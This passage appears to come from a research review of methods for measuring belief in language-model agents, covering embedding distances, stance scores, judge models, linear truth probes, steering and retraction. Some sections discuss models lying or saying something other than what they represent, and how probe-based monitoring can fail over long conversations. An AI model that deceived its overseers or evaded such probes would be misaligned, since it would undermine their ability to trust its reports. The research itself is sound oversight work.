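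The choice of encoder barely affected when the test found changes. Bridgeford and Helm repeated the group test on the public health questions with four encoders, and the rank correlations between the resulting sizes of change over the 13 intervals were all above 0.99. Changing the number of tweets in the prompt mattered more, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.87, as expected when the agents have different information. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, agreement among four similar encoders is evidence of reliability more than of validity, because all four could be responding to the arrival of COVID-19 as a subject.

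### Scoring texts for and against a claim

Researchers can get a more specific measure by choosing the claim in advance. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated online discussions among groups of 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. They scored each message with the formula

z = cos(t, a_pro) − cos(t, a_anti)

where t is the embedding of the message, and a_pro and a_anti are the embeddings of two anchor texts, one for the claim and one against it. The anti text can simply be the pro text with "It is not true that" in front. A message with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the pro text and 0.65 to the anti text scores 0.15.

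Subtracting one similarity from the other removes much of the effect of topic, because both anchors are about climate change and a message about the climate will be similar to both. If all the vectors have length 1, the score equals t·(a_pro − a_anti), which depends only on how far the message lies along the line between the anchors. In that respect, the score resembles a linear probe applied to embeddings instead of activations.

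However, the score also reflects any other differences between the anchors, such as their wording. The message "It is not true that climate change is a hoax" supports the scientific consensus but opens with the same words as the anti text. An encoder that gives too much weight to wording could score it on the wrong side. Probine and colleagues checked whether their scores depended on how they phrased the anchors. For gun control and climate change, rephrasing mainly stretched or compressed the scale. For vaccines, the scores from different phrasings agreed less closely, though the agreement was still strong. A score of 0.3 with one pair of anchors therefore may not indicate the same strength of opinion as 0.3 with another.

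The researchers also compared the scores with human judgments. They sampled 100 messages from discussions about climate change among Llama 3.1 agents. Members of the research team rated how strongly each message's writer agreed that human activities cause climate change, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated polyserial correlations, which treat the five ratings as steps on an underlying continuous scale. The correlations were moderate. The scores accurately identified messages that people rated 5, but were noisier for messages that expressed scepticism.

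One sceptical message from these discussions shows why such messages are difficult to score. It reports a correlation between carbon dioxide levels and El Niño, and suggests that natural variability makes it harder to blame climate change solely on humans. It never denies the claim outright, and most of its words could appear in a message from the other side.

This is fairly limited validation for a study of three topics and three families of models. The raters also knew the project, and they judged what each message expressed, not what the agent believed. The uneven accuracy could affect the study's main result, that agents drift towards one opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Adding a pull towards that opinion to the equations reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. But if sceptical messages tend to receive scores that are too high, a group will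 appear to drift towards agreement even when its members hold their positions. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the pull may partly result from how they measured opinions.

Probine and colleagues changed the kind of text they scored partway through, which may add to the problem. They scored the sentence in an agent's instructions that assigned it an opinion until the agent posted its first message, and then scored its messages. The first recorded change in an agent's opinion therefore comes from comparing a blunt one-sentence declaration with a post in the style of social media, and the two could score differently even if they take the same position.

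### Why a reversal can look smaller than a rewording

Encoders often give a sentence and its negation very similar vectors. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people rated almost identical in meaning to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine encoders put the original closer to a simple negation of it than to this rewording, and the ninth gave both the same similarity.

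The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5, for example, gave the rewording a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negation 0.94. For vectors of length 1, the straight-line distance is √(2 − 2cos), so the rewording is 0.60 away from the original and the negation only 0.35. A researcher who measured belief change by this distance would conclude that an agent that reworded its claim had changed its mind more than an agent that reversed its claim.

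Cao found the same tendency across a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent, encoders put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence about 52% of the time. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, they did so about 23% of the time. One likely reason is that, under the field's standard definition, sentences count as more similar when they share a topic, and "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic.

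Longer texts can make the problem worse, because the negation is a smaller part of the whole. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, call this a well-known deficiency of cosine distance. They had a language model rewrite pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, sometimes preserving the meaning and sometimes changing it. They embedded the pairs with SONAR, an encoder designed to represent sentences from many languages in a single space. Each detection method could decline to judge half of the cases. Comparing whole pairs by cosine distance still missed about 25% of the changed pairs it judged.

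Methods that used the difference between the two sentences' vectors did much better with the same encoder, and some missed fewer than 2%. It may therefore help to embed an agent's answer one sentence at a time instead of as a whole. But many of the altered sentences were easy to spot. One rewrite replaced a dry request to describe a fee with talk of "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances", which a method could detect from style alone.

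Style can affect embedding distance more than content does. Kersting and colleagues compared books with a large library of English texts by averaging the cosine distance between each book's sentence pairs and their closest matches in the library. A French translation of *Pride and Prejudice*, whose English original was in the library, had an average distance of 0.557, while *The burning of Chelsea*, which was not in the library, had a distance of 0.495. An agent that switched languages between two tests might therefore seem to have changed its views a great deal.

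Embeddings' weakness in measuring negation affects the permutation test less than it affects a single comparison. If an agent reliably switches from "the door is locked" to "the door is not locked", averaging many answers can reveal even a small shift in the embeddings, though the change is still harder to detect. Interpretation is the more serious problem, because a small but significant distance might reflect a complete reversal and a large one might reflect only a new way of writing.

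### Making encoders more sensitive to stance

One repair assumes that embeddings already contain information about negation but give it too little weight. Cao takes sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions from the separate numbers in the vectors, known as dimensions. For each dimension k, Cao calculates how much it contributes to the original's similarity to the paraphrase, minus how much it contributes to the original's similarity to the negation. Averaging this difference over many examples and rescaling it gives v_k, and the dimension's new weight is

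w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ e^(a·v_i)

The constant a controls how strongly the method favours dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations. The encoder itself stays unchanged.

Cao tested this on a benchmark that combines negation with opposites, where the task is to pick the correct paraphrase from three options. For example, "The door is open" means the same as "The door is not closed", although it shares more words with "The door is not open". Random guessing would get 33% right. The table shows the accuracy of some of the encoders before and after Cao calculated weights from 1,000 examples of the same kind.

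| Encoder | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 65.4 | 80.9 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 81.8 | 87.4 |

The last encoder is built on a language model and was the most accurate before and after the repair. But the other two encoders of that type scored only 55% and 59% before the repair, so a larger underlying model doesn't guarantee sensitivity to negation. Encoders released since Cao's tests may do better, and researchers can check this with a few dozen sentences about their own subject.

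The weights did not transfer well. When Cao calculated them from simple negations and applied them to the harder benchmark, the average accuracy of eight encoders rose only from 58.6% to 61.0%. Weights calculated from simple sentences about animals may therefore do little for an agent's discussion of a topic such as gun control.

Probine and colleagues used a more direct fix, a stance-aware encoder by Ghafouri and colleagues. It is meant to separate texts such as "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza", which express opposite opinions without using negation. The human check of the climate messages used this encoder, and the scores for sceptical messages were still noisy. The check didn't include an ordinary encoder, so it can't show how much the stance-aware one helped.

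### Judge models and stance classifiers

Researchers can also have another model classify each answer instead of measuring distances between embeddings. A stance classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories such as "for", "against" and "neither". A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the answer and written instructions for classifying the answer. A judge can take account of a "not" in a long paragraph, and researchers can instruct it to ignore style. They can also give it a category for answers that take no position, whereas an embedding score gives every text a number, even if the text is irrelevant to the claim.

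Kersting and colleagues' work allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. They asked a small language model questions about federal regulations without showing it the text. A larger model that had the text then judged whether each answer was supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. Separately, they used embeddings to score how unusual the step from question to answer was compared with steps between neighbouring sentences in the regulations.

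The median score was 1.06 for supported answers, 1.39 for unsupported ones and 1.40 for contradicted ones. A typical answer that went beyond the regulations therefore scored almost the same as one that contradicted them, although the mean was higher for contradicted answers (1.58) than for unsupported ones (1.42). The equivalent in a study of belief would be failing to distinguish an agent with no view about the door from one that has reversed its earlier belief.

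Judges also make errors, and their ratings can differ from people's, as they did in Contreras's study. A judge may rate a confident tone as a strong opinion, or assign a position based on the political associations of a phrase. If the judge and the agent come from the same developer, they may share habits that lead the judge to rate the agent's answers as clearer than a person would. Judges therefore need to be checked against human ratings of a sample, as embeddings do, and the sample should include plenty of hedged, ironic and sceptical answers.

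Embeddings are more practical than a judge model when there are many answers to compare. Bridgeford and Helm's three sets of questions produced more than 10 million answers, and Kersting and colleagues estimate that querying a language model takes at least ten times as long as computing a SONAR embedding. A judge model must also be told which claim to look for, whereas distances between embeddings can reveal a change that nobody anticipated. A sensible approach is to use distances to find the questions on which an agent's answers changed most, then have people or a judge model read a sample of answers from before and after the change.

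### What a distance needs before it can count as evidence of belief

A distance that passes a well-calibrated permutation test shows that an agent's answers changed by more than chance would explain. Bridgeford and Helm leave it to future work to separate harmless changes, such as paraphrasing, from changes that matter. Researchers studying a particular belief could start by measuring how much the distance depends on things other than the agent's stance.

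In the locked-door example, the researchers could have the agent write explanations that say the door is locked or open, each in both a terse and a chatty style. Suppose that changing "locked" to "open" moves the average vector by 0.3, while changing the style moves it by 0.6. A distance of 0.5 in a later experiment would be poor evidence that the agent had changed its mind about the door. The method would have failed a test of discriminant validity, and the researchers would need to hold style constant or use a different encoder.

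A distance also doesn't show which way an agent moved, so two agents that have moved equally far might now hold opposite views. Researchers can measure direction by drawing a line from the average "locked" answer to the average "open" answer and finding where later answers fall along it. Bridgeford and Helm did something similar when they plotted their agents along the direction that best separated Republicans from Democrats. But politicians from different parties differ in vocabulary as well as position, so movement along that line may not be a change of position. Examples written by the same agent in the same style would give a better line.

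Even then, a position on the line can't be read directly as a credence, because an answer halfway between "locked" and "open" might mean that the agent thinks the two equally likely or that it is writing about something else. To calibrate the scale, researchers could give the agent evidence of known strength, such as reports that 20%, 50% or 80% of the doors in a building are open, and check whether its answers about a randomly chosen door fall in the right order along the line. If the positions barely change between 20% and 80%, they don't measure the agent's confidence.

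An agent's instructions also affect its stance score. Bridgeford and Helm told their agents to answer as members of Congress, and Probine and colleagues assigned theirs opinions to defend. A model playing an opponent of vaccines should write like one, so an accurate stance score will reflect the role. To learn about the model's own beliefs, researchers would have to ask it about vaccines again outside the role.

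Even the most accurate score of an agent's writing measures only its stated belief, which often fails to predict its choices. If an agent's explanations change from "locked" to "open" and it also stops fetching the key, the embedding has helped detect a change that affects what the agent does. If it still fetches the key despite having nothing else to gain from it, the researchers have so far found a change only in its writing.

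## Reading beliefs from activations with linear probes

Behavioural tests and text embeddings can only detect a belief that affects what an agent writes or does during the test. A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, so it might also detect a belief that the agent isn't expressing. For a representationalist, the probe could come close to reading the belief itself. But true statements tend to have other things in common, and the probe may have learned to detect one of those instead.

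### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. The researchers ran each statement through a model and saved the activations at the last token, which was always a full stop. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole statement. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478.

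Testing the probe on statements it wasn't trained on is essential, because a linear probe with enough inputs can fit any labels. Llama-3.1-8B, the model studied most closely, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With only 1,116 statements, a probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A further check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and confirm that its accuracy on new statements drops to chance.

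Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which searches for the coefficients w that make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

w = ā_true − ā_false

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (−3, −1) for false ones. The truth direction is then (6, 2). A new statement with activations (0.2, −0.1) gets a score of 6 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1, which the logistic function turns into an output of 0.73.

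Doubling w would leave every classification unchanged but raise this output to 0.88, so researchers have to decide how to scale the scores. They can calibrate the probe on held-out statements, for example by dividing every score by a constant chosen so that about 70% of the statements with an output of 0.7 are true. But this matches the output to how often the statements are true rather than to the model's confidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 statements, but only 70 are true. Calibration will push the probe's output for them towards 0.7, so the output will no longer reflect the model's overconfidence.

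A common score for probes is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every comparison backwards scores 0.

### Learning from statements and their negations

Researchers developed the main methods in 2022 and 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements, and Marks and Tegmark used the difference of means. Burns and colleagues designed Contrast-Consistent Search to work without truth labels. It searches for a direction along which the outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as credences should. It can therefore use statements whose truth nobody knows, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars."

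Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the quantity that training has to make as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[1 − p(a⁺) − p(a⁻)]² + min{p(a⁺), p(a⁻)}²

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the statement and its negation, and p is the probe's output. The first term penalises pairs of outputs that don't add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confident answers.

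Suppose a statement has the activations (1, 2) and its negation has (−1, 2). With w = (1, 0), the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, and the total loss is 0.07. With w = (0, 1), both outputs are 0.88 and the loss is 1.36. The method therefore selects the first of these two directions. However, w = (−1, 0) has the same loss as (1, 0) but swaps the outputs, so researchers need other information to tell which direction gives true statements the higher output.

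A probe that only detected the word "not" could also achieve a loss of almost zero, by returning nearly 1 for every plain statement and nearly 0 for every negation. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activations before training. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" also switches between a statement and its negation, so a probe could still track that instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues, whom Schouten and colleagues cite, proved that many unrelated probes can have the same loss, and found that the method misses truth when some other feature of the text stands out more. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, has since extended the method with measures of how consistent a model's representations remain when a statement is inverted.

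### Four criteria and a test of them

Many features can correlate with truth on a single dataset, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than high accuracy. They use four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy criterion requires a probe's outputs to be mostly right about things the model should know. The argument for this is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. An alternative is to require only reasonable beliefs, since someone could train a model on misleading text, but it is much harder to establish what a model should reasonably believe than what is true. Requiring truth means that researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, not on claims such as "humans have free will".

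Coherence requires a probe's outputs to be consistent with each other. For example, the probe should give the same output for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on logical combinations, so if it can read a belief about Paris and a belief about Proust, it should be able to read a belief that combines them.

Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. If a model represented truth along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for plants, it might still be tracking the truth, but a researcher couldn't use the probe on a new subject without already knowing which way to read it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly about what is useful to researchers.

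Use requires the representation to affect what the model does, in the way a belief should. In their example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. As with behavioural tests, predicting the model's choice requires knowing its goal.

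Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the vector a model passes from layer to layer) and on individual attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer). Large models did well on accuracy. Steering (adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs) reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

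Their finding on uniformity is the easiest to overstate. A probe trained on many subjects has to find a direction that works for all of them, so its success shows that a shared direction exists. It doesn't show that a probe trained on one subject would find that direction, or that the model relies mainly on it in each subject. Moderate coherence is a more immediate problem for measuring belief, because a researcher can then get different results for the same agent by rephrasing a claim.

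### Negation, counting and arithmetic

In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on a set of common facts. Adding negated sentences to the set reduced the method's accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues found that the failure depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they consistently labelled true statements false and false statements true. By the middle layers, they classified negated statements well.

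A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation is positive when a statement is true, and the other is positive when the city and country it names belong together, even if the statement contains "not". Suppose also that the association signal is stronger at an early layer and the truth signal is stronger at a middle layer.

| Statement | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
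| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −3) | (−3, −1) |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

If researchers train a probe at each layer on the two plain statements, the difference of means is (2, 6) at the early layer and (6, 2) at the middle layer. "Paris is not in Australia" then scores 2 − 18 = −16 at the early layer and 18 − 2 = 16 at the middle layer. Both probes classify the plain statements perfectly, so a test without negations wouldn't distinguish them.

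At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. Probing a single layer, as many studies have done, can therefore be misleading.

Probes can perform poorly on more complex statements as well as on negated ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about whether two cities are both in one country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that required counting over five cities. A probe trained on the counting statements themselves reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about their truth that the first probe missed. Even a probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three operations.

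These failures are harder to interpret than the inversions. If the model hasn't computed whether an equation is correct, it may have no belief about it, and a good belief probe shouldn't report one. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the models' answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the probes missed a belief or the models had none. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked only at the last token, so the results might differ for larger models, or for the same models reasoning in writing.

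### How the surrounding text moves a probe

A belief should change when a model reads relevant evidence and stay the same when it reads something irrelevant. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, and the relevant premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They measured a probe's output for a proposed answer accompanied by these premises, unrelated premises, strings of random characters, or nothing.

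In Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained without premises gave an average output of 0.50 for answers on their own. With relevant premises, the average was 0.78 for answers that followed from them and 0.24 for answers they contradicted. A credence should move in these directions, but the probe also responded to irrelevant text. An unrelated premise typically moved the output about 90% as far as the relevant one, and random characters moved it slightly further than the relevant one. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 58% for unrelated premises and 52% for random characters, which is still large for text that provides no evidence.

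The effect of relevant premises is also ambiguous, because a model can work out what follows from a claim without believing it. Schouten and colleagues therefore also tested premises that the text presented as incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-trained version responded more than the base version to whether the text endorsed or rejected a premise. They suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own assessment. If so, a probe applied after a user has made a claim might measure what would be true if the user were right, which is closer to acceptance than to belief.

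Even asking a model to judge a statement can change the truth direction. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction they obtained when a model just read a statement was almost at right angles to the one they obtained after asking "Is the following correct?" A probe trained on bare statements may therefore use the wrong direction when applied to an agent answering questions.

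Conversations can have more dramatic effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" after a factual question. They gave it both answers to each question, so that they could see how it represented each of them, and summarised the results with a margin:

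Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. A question adds 3 to the margin if the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the margin for basic science questions became negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They then trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, to find a direction that separated true from false answers in either case.

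These more robust probes still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margins for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. Replaying a script written by a different model also caused the reversal.

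A reversed margin might mean that the model has changed its mind, that it is playing a character with the opposite view, or that the direction no longer represents truth for that subject. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin reversed repeatedly. The model probably wasn't changing its mind each time, and Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit a model that takes on whatever role the conversation suggests. A science fiction story on a similar theme, clearly presented as a story, had much less effect on the margin.

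Whether this makes the probe wrong depends on whose belief it is supposed to measure. The role has distorted the probe's output if the believer is the underlying model, but the output might be correct if the believer is the character or the particular instance. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation, and their four criteria don't settle the matter. A researcher who uses a probe to monitor an agent over a long task has to test the probe at several points in similar tasks, because a probe that performs well on an isolated question may not perform well fifty turns later.

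### Truth, likely text and the answer the model would give

Most true statements are more probable as text than false ones, so a truth probe might be measuring only that probability. Negated statements help to separate the two. A reply to the post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. Truth probes often still worked on these datasets, where a probe that measured only the probability of the text would have failed badly.

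A more difficult rival explanation comes from *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that probes for correctness, bias and safety mostly detect the probability that the model would give a particular answer. The paper groups all the replies that amount to the same answer into an "answer basin", whose mass is the total probability of those replies. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 40% of the time and "It's Canberra" 20% of the time, and never gives that answer in any other way, the answer's mass is 0.6.

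To separate probability mass from correctness, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model gave much more mass to the correct answer in each pair, and in the other it gave much more to the incorrect answer. The labels were accurate in both conditions, so a probe that detected correctness should have learned much the same thing from each. They then used the probes to choose answers to new questions, and compared them with a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes from the first condition beat the baseline and probes from the second did worse.

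They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer in each pair the model gave more probability. The table shows how often each method then chose the correct answer to school science questions.

| Model | Baseline (%) | Probe trained on pairs with large differences in mass (%) | Probe trained only on wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
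| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 86.6 | 83.3 |

High accuracy is poor evidence that a probe detects truth, because a probe trained without any correct answers can still identify them if the model usually favours them.

The results are less damaging if the aim is to measure belief, because when a model sincerely gives a wrong answer, a belief probe should give the same answer. They are a bigger problem when an agent's answer may differ from its belief, for example when it is lying or playing a part. A probe that tracks only the answer the agent is going to give would then be little more useful than asking the agent.

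The opposite-day experiment suggests that models contain more than this. When told to say the opposite, the model favoured the false answer, yet Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false answers both with and without the instruction. But this direction might represent the answer the model would give without the instruction. They also used a larger model trained for conversation, whereas Yu and colleagues tested models without that training. Still, answer mass at the time of the question can't account for the direction, because the direction stays the same when the favoured answer is reversed.

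The test by Yu and colleagues also implies that if researchers train a probe on statements the model tends to get wrong, the truth labels may teach the probe the reverse of what they intended. Researchers should first check that the model can answer the training questions correctly, and set aside the ones it gets wrong to test whether the probe follows the model's belief or the truth.

Artificial sequences make it possible to separate belief from predicted output more cleanly. A hidden Markov model generates symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. Two hidden states can make the same next symbol likely but lead to different symbols later, so an ideal observer's credences about the states can contain information that its prediction of the next symbol leaves out. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to recover these credences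 from the activations of ordinary language models that had read at least 15,000 symbols of such a sequence. As a control, it compared the probes' accuracy with what a representation of the next-symbol probabilities alone would allow. It also checked the method on a process called Mess3, whose credences and predictions carry the same information for a linear probe, and the activations showed no advantage over the control, as expected.

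### Information that a model doesn't use

Even if a probe reads exactly the right quantity, the model may not use it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recover an ideal observer's credences about a hidden Markov model. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, the probes were highly accurate, but interventions on the activations failed completely, even when they replaced the whole residual stream vector. The same happened at the earliest layers (0 to 2) in the paper's main experiments.

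A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model never uses the information. Later layers can still attend to earlier tokens, so the model may be able to rebuild what the researchers replaced.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-13B uses its representation of a premise. They moved the premise's activations towards falsity and measured how the output changed for an answer that depended on it. The output fell by up to about ten percentage points when the answer followed from the premise, and rose when the premise contradicted the answer. One would expect these changes if the model drew inferences from its representation of the premise.

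However, they measured the effect on the answer with the same direction they had used to edit the premise. The experiment shows that a change in one part of the text carries over to another part along that direction, but it doesn't show that the model would say anything different. Logistic regression produced the most accurate probes in their tests on the 7B model, but editing along its direction had less effect than editing along the difference of means. The most accurate probe therefore doesn't necessarily find the direction the model uses most.

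### Steering a model into retracting its answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, linked a probe to whether a model retracts a wrong answer unprompted. They asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions that tend to produce mistakes, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They kept the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when questioned separately. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give her actual birthplace when asked where she was born. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation and let the model continue. The models rarely retracted these answers, doing so between 1.5% and 26% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

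Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 examples from other question sets to detect correct answers. On the models' own answers, the probes were not very good at telling right from wrong, but they were much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Models tended to retract answers for which the probe's output was low. The models' uncertainty was a much weaker predictor of retraction. Yang and Jia take the probes to measure a momentary belief that can conflict with what the same model says when asked directly.

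They tested whether the direction influences retraction by steering with the difference of means, v:

a′ = a ± αv

Yang and Jia changed the activations only at the last token of the answer, and α set the strength of the change. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Steering towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost zero. Yang and Jia searched by hand for settings that worked well, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how strongly the models normally rely on this direction. But they obtained the direction from different questions, without using any examples of retraction, so it is probably not just a direction for apologising.

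Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Steering towards "correct" made it more likely to stop straight after the answer. When steered towards "incorrect", it tended to add details such as a birthplace, which could expose the mistake. To check for other causes, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer so that the model had to continue. They found that steering also changed how the model attended to its answer. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "incorrect" at the point of a mistake, and it then reached the right result in 20% of cases.

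This is some of the best evidence that a probe can find a state that works like a belief, because the direction predicts a behaviour it wasn't trained on, and altering the direction changes that behaviour. It is less clear that the state is a belief about correctness. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B in a similar way, by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. The vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that steering in a fixed direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

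The retraction results would also make sense if the direction represented how strongly a model favours an answer, since weakening that preference should make the model more willing to take the answer back. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model to name a politician born in New York, but instructing it to give a false answer as if it were true. A model following this instruction has no reason to retract an answer just because it believes the answer is false. Steering towards "incorrect" should therefore cause few retractions if it changes only the model's belief, but should still increase them if it weakens the model's preference for the answer.

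## Do the measures agree on the same model?

If an agent's stated answer and a probe of the same agent both measure what it believes about a door, they should usually agree when the agent is looking at the same grid. We should expect some conflicts, because an agent can lie or answer carelessly. But if the two often conflict and nothing explains why, at least one of them is measuring something other than belief.

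### Answers and probes

By 2023, several studies had found that probes were slightly better than models' own answers at telling true from false, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations. They asked two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, three sets of factual questions and took the more probable of two answers as the model's answer. They also trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether an answer was correct. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe rated "no" as more likely to be correct.

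If the models were lying, the probe should be confidently right and the answer confidently wrong in many cases. Liu and colleagues found few such cases. In most conflicts, either the probe or the answer gave a probability close to 0.5. Such conflicts can arise even when both measure the same credence. For example, if an agent's credence that a door is open is 0.5, two slightly noisy measures might put it at 0.53 and 0.48. These differ by only 0.05, but they count as disagreeing because they fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

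Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims, produced many apparent lies. The models' answers to it were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably change the pattern. The probes also had an advantage because, unlike the models, they had been trained on labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on such examples, it answered more accurately than the probe on two of the three sets of questions.

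However, noise and poor prompts don't explain all the disagreement. On school science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a sharper contrast. Probes could detect when a model was reasoning from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether its output looked plausible. The probes were still not good at predicting what the model would do.

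### Several measures of confidence

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures of confidence in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same questions about facts and mathematics. The measures were the confidence the models stated when asked, how much ten sampled answers to each question differed in meaning, and probes trained on the activations from before the model began to answer. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other two measures, with a correlation of 0.086. The probes and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most cases.

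That moderate agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict how much a model's ten answers would vary. The probes may also have relied on the wording of the questions. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

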